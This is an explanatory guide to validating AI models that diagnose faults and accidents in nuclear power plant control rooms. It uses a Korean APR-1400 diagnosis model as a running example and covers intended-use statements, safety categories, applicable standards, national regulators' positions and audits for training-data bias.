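# Validating AI accident-diagnosis models for nuclear power plant control rooms

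## What a diagnosis model does in a control room

A diagnosis model is a neural network that identifies the fault or accident under way in a nuclear power plant from the plant's signals over time. Its output goes to the operators in the main control room, who decide how to respond. Researchers have been building such models since the early 1990s, mostly from simulated events, because real ones are rare. Validating a model means gathering evidence that its diagnoses are good enough for a particular use in a particular plant. This requires some knowledge of the plant, how operators find a fault without a model, and what the network computes.

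### The plant and its faults

Most of the world's nuclear plants use pressurized water reactors, which have two separate loops of water. *An Application of ASP in Nuclear Engineering* (Hanna, Trieu and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. Pumps drive water through the primary loop, where it absorbs heat from the nuclear fuel and high pressure keeps it from boiling. In the steam generator, this heat passes through the walls of many thin tubes into the secondary loop, where water at lower pressure boils into steam that drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer holds the primary pressure steady with heaters and water sprays, and relief valves release any excess.

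An abnormal event is a fault that disturbs the plant but has not yet shut the reactor down, such as a leaking valve or a pump that stops. A reactor trip is the rapid shutdown, usually automatic, in which control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. The fuel still gives off heat after a trip, so cooling has to continue. For diagnosis, an accident is an event serious enough to trip the reactor and require the operators to use their emergency procedures.

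Three accidents come up often in work on diagnosis. In a loss of coolant, primary water escapes through a broken pipe or an open valve. In a steam generator tube rupture, one of the thin tubes breaks and slightly radioactive primary water flows into the secondary loop. In a steam line break, a pipe carrying steam away from the steam generator fails, and the escaping steam cools the primary loop too fast. All three make the primary pressure fall, so an operator cannot tell them apart by pressure alone and has to look for other signs, such as radiation in the secondary loop, which points to a broken tube.

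### How operators find the fault

Operators diagnose an event by looking for the written procedure whose entry conditions, the alarms and readings that should be present if it applies, match what they see. According to *Consistency check algorithm for validation and re-diagnosis* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022), operators of the APR-1400, a 1,400-megawatt South Korean reactor, have only seven emergency procedures to choose from after a trip, and the choice takes a few minutes. For abnormal events, they have 82 procedures with 224 sub-procedures, each sub-procedure covering a different cause.

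Finding the right procedure is therefore harder in milder events. Different faults share symptoms, and one fault can set off several alarms that affect each other. If the operators pick the wrong procedure, or take too long to find the right one, the disturbance can grow until the reactor trips. A diagnosis model is meant to shorten the search by naming a candidate procedure. The entry conditions still apply, so an operator can check the named procedure against the alarms and readings, provided there is time and the operator actually does it.

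The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, is the standard example of the harm a wrong diagnosis can do. In the timeline of Hanna and colleagues, the pumps feeding the secondary loop stopped, the primary pressure rose, and within seven seconds a relief valve on the pressurizer opened, as designed. The reactor tripped four seconds later. When the pressure fell, the valve should have closed, but it stuck open. The operators took a light on the control panel to mean that the valve had shut, but the light showed only that its solenoid, the electromagnet that operates it, had lost power.

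Emergency pumps began injecting water about two minutes into the event. The water level in the pressurizer was rising because steam was forming in the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the plant had no instrument that showed the water level in the core, so the operators judged it from the pressurizer and concluded that the core was covered. They had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely. Less than five minutes into the accident they throttled the emergency pumps, and coolant kept escaping until someone closed a backup valve 2 hours and 22 minutes after the start. Part of the core melted. The NRC describes a failure of diagnosis, in which the operators did not recognise a loss of coolant.

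Hanna and colleagues mention two signs of the leak: an alarm for high water in the sump of the containment building, which the operators missed, and the primary water reaching its boiling point. A network that took in all these signals at once might have inferred the leak. But it would also have taken in the misleading valve signal, and it could have learned to rely on that signal if the valve light had been correct in every simulated accident in its training data.

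### From signals to probabilities

A classifier is a model that assigns its input to one of a fixed list of classes. Here the input is a time series, a table with one row of plant readings for each second, and the classes are events or the procedures that go with them. Many diagnosis models use a recurrent network, which processes the table row by row. At each second, it computes a new internal state, a list of numbers, from the previous state and the latest readings. A slow fall in pressure over 40 seconds therefore produces a different state from a sudden drop to the same value. Two common designs, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM), have adjustable gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step.

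From the state the network computes one score, *z*, for each class. A standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*(class *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)]

The network gives each class a probability between 0 and 1, and these probabilities add up to 1. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights over thousands of labelled examples so that the correct class gets a higher probability.

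A softmax probability measures how far one listed class is ahead of the others, with no allowance for a fault that is not on the list. Reading 0.98 as a 98% chance of being right can therefore be badly wrong. In an invented example, a model scores three classes, loss of coolant, tube rupture and steam line break, at 6, 2 and 1. Softmax gives loss of coolant a probability of 0.976. Now suppose an unlisted fault occurs instead, and every score is five points lower, at 1, −3 and −4. Loss of coolant still gets 0.976, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

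The model's probabilities can also be unreliable when the fault is on the list, because training fits them to simulator data. If sensors in the real plant behave differently from those in the simulator, diagnoses given at 98% may not be right 98% of the time. The only way to find out is to compare the model's diagnoses with known outcomes under the conditions of use.

### A two-stage model for the APR-1400

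The model that Kim and colleagues built at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST) in South Korea is a good example to follow in detail because their paper explains closely how they built it and examines its errors. Real plants have too few records of abnormal events to train on, so the team used a full-scope simulator, software that reproduces nearly all of a plant's systems. The simulator was 3KEYMASTER, a commercial product, set up as a 1,400-megawatt pressurized water reactor.

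Each run simulated one event and began with the plant at full power and nothing wrong. A script then injected a malfunction, such as a valve that failed to close or a pump that stopped, and the simulator recorded 2,829 signals once a second for 60 seconds. The team varied the size and timing of the malfunctions to produce 10,190 runs, including 300 of normal operation.

One run holds 169,740 numbers, too many for a network to handle conveniently. The team compressed them with principal component analysis, which replaces many signals with a few weighted sums chosen to keep as much of the variation in the data as possible. Twenty of these sums, called components, kept more than 99% of the variation and reduced each run to 1,200 numbers. This much compression is believable because many plant measurements change together. But a signal that barely varies can still be useful for diagnosis if it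 changes for only one fault, and the compression could in principle discard it.

Diagnosis then takes place in two stages. The first network chooses among 20 labels: 19 abnormal procedures and the normal state. A second, smaller network, trained for the chosen procedure, picks the sub-procedure. If the first stage selects the procedure for the charging water system, which supplies water to the primary loop, the second distinguishes among a pump trip, a valve fault and a leaking line. With two stages, neither network needs a long list of classes. Kim and colleagues built the system twice, once with GRUs and once with LSTMs, and both versions were right in more than 98% of simulated test runs.

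If the first stage picks the wrong procedure, every sub-procedure the second stage can choose from is also wrong. Kim and colleagues noticed that the second network's probabilities often fluctuated in such cases, which they thought could be a warning of misdiagnosis. For eight of the 19 procedures, however, the simulated data covered only one sub-procedure. Softmax over a single class always returns 1, so the second stage's probability would have stayed at 1 even after a mistake in the first. They therefore pooled these eight procedures into three groups, each sharing one second-stage network, so that every network had at least two sub-procedures to choose from. This reduced the number of second-stage networks from 19 to 14.

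The model covers only 19 of the reactor's 82 abnormal procedures and 34 of the 224 sub-procedures. If an event belongs to one of the other 63 procedures, the model will still assign it one of its 20 labels.

### From the first neural advisers to late 2026

The idea is more than three decades old. Kim and colleagues' history includes an early neural network, presented by Horiguchi and colleagues in 1991, that diagnosed the causes of abnormalities from patterns in 49 plant parameters. In 1996, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) brought specialists together in Manchester to discuss computer aids for operators. According to the IAEA's *Use of computers to enhance nuclear power plant diagnosis and operator response* (1998), plants were then using neural networks mainly to clean up signals, detect errors and compress data. The specialists judged that neither neural networks nor expert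 systems, which reason from hand-written rules, were yet mature enough for emergencies.

Later networks were more capable but usually still narrow. One from 2007 distinguished four kinds of event, and one from 2018 used 36 parameters. Kim and colleagues object that most of this work dealt with emergencies and used few signals, so it helps little with the many abnormal procedures. Their own group's models, from 2020 onwards, were intended to address these limits.

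Hanna and colleagues criticise statistical methods, including neural networks, for being opaque and relying on simulated data. They instead encode the plant as facts and logical rules, from which a program can derive a diagnosis and the reasons for it. They tried this on the Three Mile Island data. The explanations are an advantage, but the test was easy because Hanna and colleagues picked the 16 variables partly for their relevance to that accident, and operators in the middle of an event have no such list.

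By late 2026 the South Korean nuclear industry uses artificial intelligence, though mostly for jobs other than accident diagnosis. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), which runs the country's nuclear plants, has its own generative AI platform. In July, *한컴, 원전 AX 주도한다…한수원에 '한컴어시스턴트' 공급* (Han, 2026) reported that the software company Hancom was supplying KHNP with a document-writing assistant for use on a closed network. In November, *원전 업무에도 AI 에이전트 심는다…네이버클라우드, 한수원과 맞손* (Han, 2026) reported that KHNP and Naver Cloud were moving on to AI agents that plant staff can build for their own work. These are office tools, and a headline about AI in nuclear plants may well refer only to tools of this kind.

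KHNP also uses AI to monitor machinery. Its monitoring centre analyses vibration in pumps, generators and turbines, and between August 2022 and May 2024 it issued 285 alarms, of which 58 led to action, according to The Korea Times (2024). This is closer to diagnosis, and it runs on real plant data. But checking whether a particular machine is wearing out is very different from identifying which of 82 procedures operators should open.

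In South Korea, neural networks that attempt the second task are still prototypes. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) has been developing an operator support system since 2022, and *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks in AI-Based Nuclear Power Plant Operator Support System* (Chae, Kim and Koo, 2024) describes its parts. The first module checks incoming signals. It passes on data that resemble the training data, examines the rest further and reconstructs signals that appear to be damaged. The further examination is important because a new kind of fault also produces unfamiliar signals, and reconstructing them to resemble familiar values would hide the fault.

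For the second module, which handles diagnosis, KAERI was considering knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. It was trying this across several simulators in the hope of making diagnoses less dependent on any one of them. A third module predicts how the plant will behave and how long remains before a reactor trip. The last module suggests actions, following the abnormal procedures when there is a single fault. When several faults occur at once, no standard procedure exists, and the module uses reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error in a simulated plant. KAERI planned to evaluate the finished system on KHNP's simulation testbed.

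*Functional Requirements of an Intelligent Decision Support System Prototype in Korean NPPs* (Jang and Koo, 2025) almost certainly describes the same system, since the modules match and both papers list the same research grant. The system gives advice but cannot control the plant, and its designers class it as a non-safety system. Operators would see the diagnosis, the reasons for it and the model's confidence on their information displays. Engineers would train the models outside the plant and send in finished versions.

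A year later the system was still a prototype. In *Extended Testing Strategies for Enhancing Reliability of an Intelligent Decision Support System*, Jang and Koo (2026) say they must validate it on simulator data because the use of real operating data is restricted. They also describe a safety mode that blocks the system's advice and sounds an alarm when confidence falls below a threshold. The paper explains how to test this mechanism but reports no results. The mechanism's usefulness depends on how confidence is calculated, because a threshold on a plain softmax probability would let through advice on the unlisted fault that scores 0.976.

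KAERI researchers are also testing language models. *Toward LLM-Based Operational Support for NPP Transient Scenarios* (Choi, 2026) mentions a neural decision-support system called ADVISOR, which is still in development and is probably the system discussed above. The paper presents an experimental "co-pilot" that would run on top of ADVISOR and converse with operators. Choi fine-tuned four language models on nine simulated abnormal events. Two identified the event correctly in every test, and the other two did so in 93.3% of cases. The fastest model took 11.5 seconds to answer and the slowest took 136, so all four took at least 320 times as long as a conventional neural network. Because the language models sometimes made false statements, Choi's design compares the language model's diagnosis with the neural network's and alerts the operator if they differ. This should catch many errors, but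 two models that learned from the same simulator may agree on a wrong answer.

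## Defining the intended use and finding the standards that apply

Validation starts with a written statement of the model's intended use, because the same model can be good enough for one use and unsafe for another. The use also determines which rules apply, so a developer who collects standards before defining it will probably collect some of the wrong ones. According to *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers US nuclear regulation, the rules may differ even within plant operations, for example between an AI system for training and one for planning maintenance.

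### Writing the statement of use

In September 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They advise developers to describe what the AI should do, which tasks go to it and which stay with people, what new tasks it creates, how people interact with it and whether they can intervene. For a diagnosis model, the statement should therefore cover the events and plant states, the time allowed, what operators see and may do, and what happens if the model is wrong or silent. An invented statement for the model of Kim and colleagues might read:

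> The model identifies one candidate abnormal procedure, and a sub-procedure within it, after a single fault that starts while the plant is steady at full power. It covers the 19 procedures and 34 sub-procedures in the attached list. It gives its first result within 60 seconds of the first alarm. The display shows the identified procedure, its entry conditions and the current reading for each condition. Operators may use the result to choose which procedure to read first, but they may not begin any step until they have confirmed the entry conditions. If the model gives no result, or the conditions do not match, operators search the procedures as they would without the model. The display switches off when the reactor trips.

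The limits in the first two sentences come from the training data, so the results of Kim and colleagues don't show how the model performs during start-up, at low power, with two faults at once or when one pump is out for maintenance. Plants do spend time in these states, so either the display has to switch off in them or the developer has to simulate more runs that cover them.

The list of events is harder to enforce, because the model also labels faults that are not on the list. The statement can at least warn operators about this and require testers to include such faults in their tests.

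The time allowed needs a defined starting point because nobody in a plant knows when a fault begins, as the developer does in a simulation. The statement could specify that time is counted from the first alarm, as above, or that the model produces a new answer every second from the latest minute of data. These uses need different tests because a model that answers continuously has many more chances to be wrong.

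How much evidence the model needs depends largely on what operators may do with its diagnosis. If they may act on it at once, an error can lead directly to a wrong action on the plant, whereas most errors will only cause delay if operators must first confirm the entry conditions. A cautious plant might tell operators to reach their own diagnosis before looking at the model's. This would guard against misplaced trust, but it would also give up most of the time the model was supposed to save.

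The intended use should also define what operators see when the model gives no advice. A blank display could mean that the plant is healthy, that the model has crashed or that a safety mode has blocked its advice, so each of these should look different on the screen. If the model of Kim and colleagues labels a real fault as normal, it could falsely reassure operators. Falling back on the ordinary search works only if crews stay in practice, which is why the three regulators recommend considering minimum qualifications for jobs that AI assists.

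### Significance of failure and autonomy

The same paper contains a chart with two axes. One is the significance of an AI failure for safety or security. The other is autonomy, which runs from AI that informs human decisions to AI that acts with little or no human oversight. The axes divide AI systems into four regions:

| | People decide, with help from AI | AI decides, with little or no human involvement |
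|---|---|---|
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region three, e.g. aids for designing or maintaining safety systems | Region four, e.g. AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |
| Failure has minimal or no effect | Region one, where developers may have more flexibility | Region two, where people may have less time to respond to faults |

A diagnosis model that only gives advice seems to belong on the left of the chart, but its height is less obvious. In an abnormal event, the automatic protection systems are still there if the crew makes a mistake, so a misdiagnosis would probably lead to a reactor trip that the crew could have avoided. Avoidable trips still matter, as the regulators show with the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. If the turbine then trips more often, so does the reactor, and its safety systems have to work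 more than they should. A diagnosis model that delays the crew could have the same effect.

Three Mile Island showed that the significance is high for accidents, so a model that advises on them belongs in region three at least. A model that covers only abnormal events probably lies near the border between regions one and three, and its owner should argue for the lower position event by event. The regulators offer the chart as one way to think about risk and do not claim that it measures risk, so it cannot settle where a model belongs.

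### Whether operators can check the advice in time

Regions three and four differ in whether people can verify the output before anyone acts on it. The regulators add that verification may be technically possible but not "within a reasonable time limit". A model that only advises operators can therefore fall in region four if they have no time to do more than follow its advice.

A developer can test this with simple arithmetic. Let *T* be the time from the first alarm to the point the crew must not reach, such as a reactor trip. Let *d* be the time until the model answers, *c* the time to check the entry conditions, *s* the time to find the right procedure without help and *r* the time to carry out the steps that stop the disturbance. If the model is right, the crew succeeds when

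*d* + *c* + *r* ≤ *T*

If the model is wrong and the check exposes the error, the crew still has to find the right procedure, so the condition becomes

*d* + *c* + *s* + *r* ≤ *T*

Suppose *T* is 12 minutes, *d* is 1, *c* is 2, *s* is 6 and *r* is 4. Without the model, the crew needs 10 minutes and succeeds. Correct advice cuts this to 7. With wrong advice, the crew needs 13 minutes and fails, even though the operators checked the advice properly and rejected it. Testing the model only with correct advice would not reveal this failure.

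These sums assume that the crew waits for the model and that a failed check does not narrow the search. If one operator starts searching at the first alarm while another checks the advice, wrong advice adds little time and the total falls back to about 10 minutes. The statement of use could require this division of work if the control room has enough people. The real times have to come from crews in a training simulator, and they will vary, so slow crews matter more than the average.

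The developer can remove events that fail the second condition from the model's list. If they stay on the list, the regulators' test for region four requires either that the AI function properly or that more robust systems limit the damage when it fails. The arithmetic also does not account for a wrong procedure whose entry conditions happen to match, which can occur when faults share symptoms.

### Safety categories and the standards that follow from them

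The statement of use also determines the safety category. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard IEC 61226 sorts the functions of a plant's instrumentation, control and electrical systems by their importance to safety. Broadly, category A functions play the main part in preventing an accident from having unacceptable consequences, category B functions support them and category C functions contribute indirectly. Functions with no role in safety fall outside the categories.

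The category determines the software standard, which is IEC 60880 for category A and IEC 62138 for categories B and C. The corresponding U.S. standard for computers in safety systems is IEEE 7-4.3.2, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE).

KAERI's designers chose a non-safety class for their operator support system. That class is defensible for a model that advises on abnormal events as long as crews can diagnose every event in time without it. It would stop being defensible if the plant reduced its control room staff, or assumed faster responses in its safety analysis, because it had the model. The CNSC, ONR and NRC mention two questions relevant to an AI tool's class: whether it can miss an existing fault, and whether people can verify its output by other means. A diagnosis model can miss a fault, so the case for a low class rests mostly on the second question.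 The regulators consider fault tolerance and software verification important even for a non-safety system.

The main documents, and their status, are these:

| Document | Subject | Status | Relevance to a diagnosis model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61226 | Safety categories | Published standard | Applies to the function, whatever the technology |
| IEC 60880 | Software for category A functions | Published standard | Unlikely to apply to advice alone, but a useful benchmark |
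| IEC 62138 | Software for category B and C functions | Published standard | The natural starting point if the advice has a safety category |
| IEEE 7-4.3.2 | Computers in safety systems | Published standard | The US starting point for a safety use |
| IEC 60964, 61839, 61771 and 61772 | Control room design, division of tasks, verification and displays | Published standards | Apply to the display and the crew's tasks |
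| NUREG-0700 | Review of control room interfaces | NRC review guidance | Helps reviewers judge the display |
| IEC TR 63468 | AI in nuclear facilities | Technical report of May 2023 | Background, with no requirements |
| IEC TS 45A-1671 | Explainability of AI | Proposal for a new document | Would not apply to systems important to safety |

Most of these documents are listed in the annex to the three regulators' paper, which is useful but dated. For example, it cites the 2002 revision of NUREG-0700, which the NRC replaced in 2020. It also omits IEC 60964, the entry point to the IEC's control room standards, and IEC 63351, the entry point for human factors. The IEC's *Nuclear facilities* (2025), or IEC TR 63400, is a newer overview of the IEC's nuclear standards. Its second edition, published in December 2025, covers changes since 2021, including new publications on AI. Before citing a clause,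 a validator should check which edition is current and which one the plant's licence names.

The IEC's *Nuclear facilities* (2023), or IEC TR 63468, is of limited use here. It surveys AI for nuclear plants and proposes a family of future standards, but it sets no requirements because it is a technical report, the lowest of four levels in the IEC's nuclear series. The IEC concentrated on non-safety uses because the technology was still changing and regulators had not yet established a framework, though it did not rule out safety uses. The main text covers operational decision support, but accident identification appears in an annex on uses beyond the responsible subcommittee's scope.

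The British Standards Institution (BSI) invited comments on a more specific proposal about explainability. Its *New Work Item Proposal* describes a document with requirements and guidance on how well people should be able to understand an AI system's output. The proposal's sponsors argue that general explainability standards do not fit the life cycle that nuclear standards prescribe. But the scope excludes instrumentation and control systems important to safety. The finished document could therefore apply to a non-safety adviser such as KAERI's, but not to a model in any of the three safety categories, where a wrong diagnosis could do the most harm.

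### A short gap analysis

The three regulators' paper includes an example almost exactly like this case, in which a plant wants an AI system in its control room to help operators make decisions. The regulators write that no specific standards exist for such a system. They think it would be reasonable to expect the plant to find the closest standards and guidance, work out where these do not fit, and manage the remaining risk. The plant could fill the gaps by using AI techniques that show how the system might fail, or by adding conventional systems to which existing standards fully apply.

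The table applies this approach to a model that advises on abnormal events. It is a starting point, and a real analysis would go clause by clause.

| Requirement | What applies unchanged | What does not fit a trained network | What could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign a safety category (IEC 61226) | The whole method, because the category depends on the function | One network may cover events of very different importance | Categorise by the most serious event, or shorten the list |
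| Specify the software and trace each requirement to the code (IEC 62138, IEC 60880) | Specifications for data input, display and alarms | Training sets the weights, so no line of code corresponds to a particular fault | A specification for the training data and a minimum performance for each event |
| Verify the software (IEEE 1012, IEC 60880) | Independent reviewers, test plans and records | A passed test gives little assurance about unfamiliar inputs | Tests on separate runs and unlisted events, and a detector for unfamiliar inputs |
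| Keep the design simple and its failures known (general engineering principle) | Separation from control and protection systems | The network can fail in ways that nobody foresaw | A conventional program that checks the entry conditions |
| Design displays and divide tasks between people and machines (IEC 60964, IEC 61839, NUREG-0700) | Rules on legibility, alarms and workload | Operators cannot follow the network's logic as they can that of a simple circuit | Live entry conditions beside the advice, a sign of uncertainty and trials with crews |
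| Control changes (IEEE 828) | Version numbers, approvals and records | Accuracy can fall when the plant changes, even if the software stays the same | Monitoring in service and rules for retraining |
| Protect against attack (IEC 62645) | Access control and separate networks | An attacker could change diagnoses by altering the training data | Controlled storage and checks of the data |

The lack of a specification causes many of the other gaps. Adelard, a safety consultancy working for ONR, explains in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) that AI systems generally lack a specification of their expected behaviour and produce their outputs by an opaque process. This makes it hard to analyse hazards in advance, and testing can only partly compensate. Adelard therefore recommends looking at the whole system, including its operators, before analysing the AI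 component.

Adelard also assumes that training stops before the model goes into service. If a model kept learning in the plant, its owner would have to show that every possible change in behaviour was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. The statement of intended use should therefore say that the model's weights are fixed in service.

The program that checks entry conditions is probably the most useful item in the last column. It could compare the named procedure's entry conditions with current readings and highlight any mismatch. Engineers could write it as ordinary software and verify it under existing standards. It would work the same way regardless of how the network reached its answer. It would not catch every error, because several procedures may have similar entry conditions.

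The three regulators point out that engineering standards favour the simplest suitable technology. If a program can check one procedure's entry conditions, it can check those of all 82 procedures and list the ones that match. The developer should therefore show that the network does better than such a program, for instance by giving the right answer sooner or by distinguishing faults that set off the same alarms.

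### Binding requirements and discussion papers

Standards bind a plant only when a law, regulation or licence condition adopts them. The IEC describes its publications as recommendations. In the United States, for example, a federal regulation incorporates an engineering code on testing equipment in service, as Raj Iyengar of the NRC notes in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (2026).

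Much of the recent writing on AI has no such force, even when it carries a regulator's name. The CNSC, ONR and NRC state that their joint paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that one regulator's acceptance of an AI system does not commit the others. The NRC attaches a similar notice to a technical report on a machine-learning anomaly detector. These papers are good evidence of what reviewers are likely to ask, but it would be a mistake for a developer to claim that a model "complies with" one of them.

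### Regulators' positions by country

The United States has produced the most detailed material. In June 2023 the NRC began assessing whether its rules could accommodate AI. The Southwest Research Institute carried out the work and examined more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations. The report came out in October 2024. The NRC calls the framework "generally sufficient" but says clarification could help in some areas.

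Nuclear Engineering International reports that the researchers asked whether each guide's subject leaves room for AI, whether the guide is flexible enough to allow it, and whether it helps a reviewer evaluate it. They found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight groups, including software for safety uses, testing before operation, and training and human factors. The main potential conflict was with regulations that assume a person will perform some action, which is a small problem for a model that leaves every action to the operators. Evaluation is a larger problem for a diagnosis model, because a framework can be flexible enough to permit AI and still give a reviewer little help in deciding whether a particular network is good enough.

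An NRC working group then considered what to do, and Matt Dennis described its progress in September 2025 in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (2025). The assessment had recommended new guidance on data quality, tests and documentation that cover rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing of AI predictions. The group preferred to issue such guidance subject by subject, in formats ranging from a desk guide for staff to a general regulatory guide on AI. New regulations and reliance on professional bodies' AI standards were among its least preferred options. Dennis acknowledged that, without guidance, applicants and reviewers both struggle to tell whether an application is complete, and said that early meetings had helped.

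The NRC has also conducted a practice review, which *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes. Argonne National Laboratory prepared a mock application for a fault-diagnosis tool, and Sandia National Laboratories evaluated it. The reviewers asked how the developers had divided the data for training, tuning and testing, how accuracy varied with each input, and what happened when a faulty sensor was removed. They also asked how the developers set the detection threshold, whether the uncertainty estimates were calibrated, and what performance the tool had to reach before deployment. All of these questions would apply to Kim and colleagues' model.

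The evaluators proposed a checklist for deciding whether an application is ready for review. It rates performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability on four levels. The top level for performance requires tests with the end user, so a model with results only from simulated runs would reach the third level at best. Vilim and colleagues also concluded that the required accuracy should be based on how the AI affects the system's safety, so whether 98% accuracy is enough depends on the consequences of the errors in the other 2%.

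The exercise is the closest public precedent for a diagnosis model, but its tool combined a physics-based model with probabilistic reasoning, so reviewers did not have to assess an opaque neural network. The tool also monitored equipment that purifies liquid sodium in a test facility and did not advise a control room crew. The report on the exercise was still a draft in March 2026, according to the agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*.

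More recent US work concerns equipment monitoring. In May 2026 Iyengar presented a way to decide how much scrutiny a monitoring system needs, based on how important the component is to risk, whether the system describes, diagnoses or predicts, what its failure could cause, and how mature the technology is. A new diagnostic network would probably receive more scrutiny than a proven descriptive one. The NRC was still developing a framework for machine learning in equipment monitoring, and it covered only passive components.

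Following an executive order of 29 September 2026, the NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and "AI" with "SI" (*Super Intelligence*, 2026). The terms refer to the same technology, so a search of the agency's website needs both. The NRC's latest AI plan, *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, covers the agency's own use of AI and has no criteria for plant systems.

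In the United Kingdom, the law sets goals and lets the operating company choose how to meet them. The company must show that it has reduced risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking further precautions unless their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This binding duty applies to a diagnosis model as it does to any other equipment. In *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), ONR adds that a plant may need extra protective measures during commissioning and early operation, until the company understands the risks of a new AI system. For a diagnosis model, this could mean initially hiding its advice from the crew.

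That document reports on a seven-month project in which regulators and companies discussed two uses of AI. They found no fundamental conflict with existing regulation, and ONR (2026) concluded that the UK framework suits AI well. However, both uses involved analysing images, which an inspector can usually look at again later, so the finding is weaker evidence for advice that operators have to check within minutes. ONR also stresses that the findings are not a formal regulatory position and that a separate team would assess any real application.

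The joint paper is the main source for Canada's position. Its annex lists the CNSC's reactor design document, REGDOC-2.5.2, among the general requirements and guidance.

Sweden has published a literature review but no criteria. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority commissioned the review, *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025), and states that the views in it are not necessarily its own. Håkansson and Blackett call for careful validation under varied conditions and for common guidelines across the industry. In the foreword, the authority says it sees no need for specific short-term measures beyond following developments and spreading knowledge among its staff.

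The IAEA influences international practice mostly through its general safety guides, including SSG-30 on safety classification, SSG-39 on instrumentation and control, and SSG-51 on human factors. The IEC's nuclear standards put these guides into practice. None of the three guides is specific to AI. The IAEA's 2022 publication on AI, which Adelard cites, summarises the state of the art and is not a safety guide.

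The IAEA also cooperates in RegLab, a Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) project in which regulators, plant owners and developers work through hypothetical cases. The first case was an AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data, a task close to diagnosis. According to the NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, the participants decided that explainability alone cannot justify an AI system with high safety implications. They also wanted independent layers of protection and evidence that the data are representative and well managed. They recommended work on standards for verifying and validating AI, which suggests that they did not consider the existing ones adequate.

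South Korea matters most for the running example because the APR-1400 is a Korean design. The NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) reports that KAERI hosted a RegLab workshop on Jeju island in May 2026, where about 40 participants discussed the safety of AI, including AI under human supervision. But KAERI is a developer in this field, and the NEA does not list the country's regulator, the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, among the supporting bodies. A Korean plant that wants to use a diagnosis model would need to take its statement of use and gap analysis to the commission before paying for thousands of simulated runs that might cover the wrong events.

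## Finding bias that comes from the training data

Training-data bias is a systematic difference between the training data and the conditions of use that distorts the model's diagnoses. An ordinary accuracy test rarely exposes it, because the test runs usually come from the same simulator and scripts as the training runs and share their flaws. The most troublesome result is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no physical link to the fault. A model that relies on a shortcut can score very well until it is used at a plant where the feature no longer accompanies the fault.

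Validators can look for bias by first auditing the training data to find out which biases are possible, then experimenting on the trained model to find out which ones affect its diagnoses. The audit takes less work, and its results narrow down which experiments to run.

### Auditing the data

The audit needs a table with one row for every run the developer simulated, including discarded runs. Each row gives the event, the size and start time of the fault, the plant's starting state, the simulator version and, if the run was discarded, the reason why. Most of the checks below can then be done with counts or simple plots.

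| Bias | Effect on diagnoses | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing events | The model gives an unlisted fault the label of a listed one | Compare the training events with the plant's full list of procedures and its event records |
| Narrow range of starting states | The model mistakes an unusual but healthy plant for a faulty one, or misses a fault that looks different at another power level | Compare the starting values with several years of operating records |
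| Uneven class sizes | The model favours common events and misses rare ones | Count the runs for each label and calculate accuracy label by label |
| Unrealistic fault timing | The model expects faults to start at a certain second or reach full size at once | Plot start times and growth rates, then shift some runs by a few seconds and diagnose them again |
| Label errors | The model learns the errors, and the test counts some correct answers as wrong | Ask an engineer who cannot see the labels to diagnose a random sample |
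| Filtered runs | The model never meets the cases the developer removed, and its accuracy looks better than it is | Obtain the discarded runs and diagnose them |
| Simulator artefacts | The model relies on patterns that the real plant does not produce | Match every input to a real instrument, and try to predict the event from the seconds before it starts |

The last check works because the signals contain no information about a fault before it begins. If a simple classifier can still predict the event from the seconds before the fault, something else in the data is correlated with the label. For example, the developer may have simulated one event from a different saved state than the others. In the data of Kim and colleagues, always guessing one of the largest procedures would give an accuracy of about 9%, so a result well above that would be suspicious.

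### Missing events and starting states in the running example

Kim and colleagues chose their 19 procedures by picking events whose symptoms the simulator reproduced well enough, favouring those that are likely or have serious consequences. This is reasonable for research, but it biases the list towards events with clear symptoms. Accuracy on these 19 procedures is therefore probably a poor guide to how well the same method would handle the other 63.

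None of the 19 titles concerns the electrical supply, the control rods or failed instruments, so a lost power supply, a dropped control rod and a drifting sensor are all untested. The drifting sensor is the most troublesome because its readings can resemble a listed event. If a pressure sensor on the pressurizer drifts downwards, its readings will look like the start of the low-pressure event that the model has learned. For each missing procedure, the validator should find the listed procedure with the most similar entry conditions, because that is the one the model is most likely to choose confidently by mistake.

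The training data also lacks some causes of the events covered by the 19 procedures. For the closed cooling water system in the turbine building, the only simulated cause is a pump trip, so a leak in that system would be new to the model. The first network might still choose the right procedure for a leak, but the test results don't show that it would.

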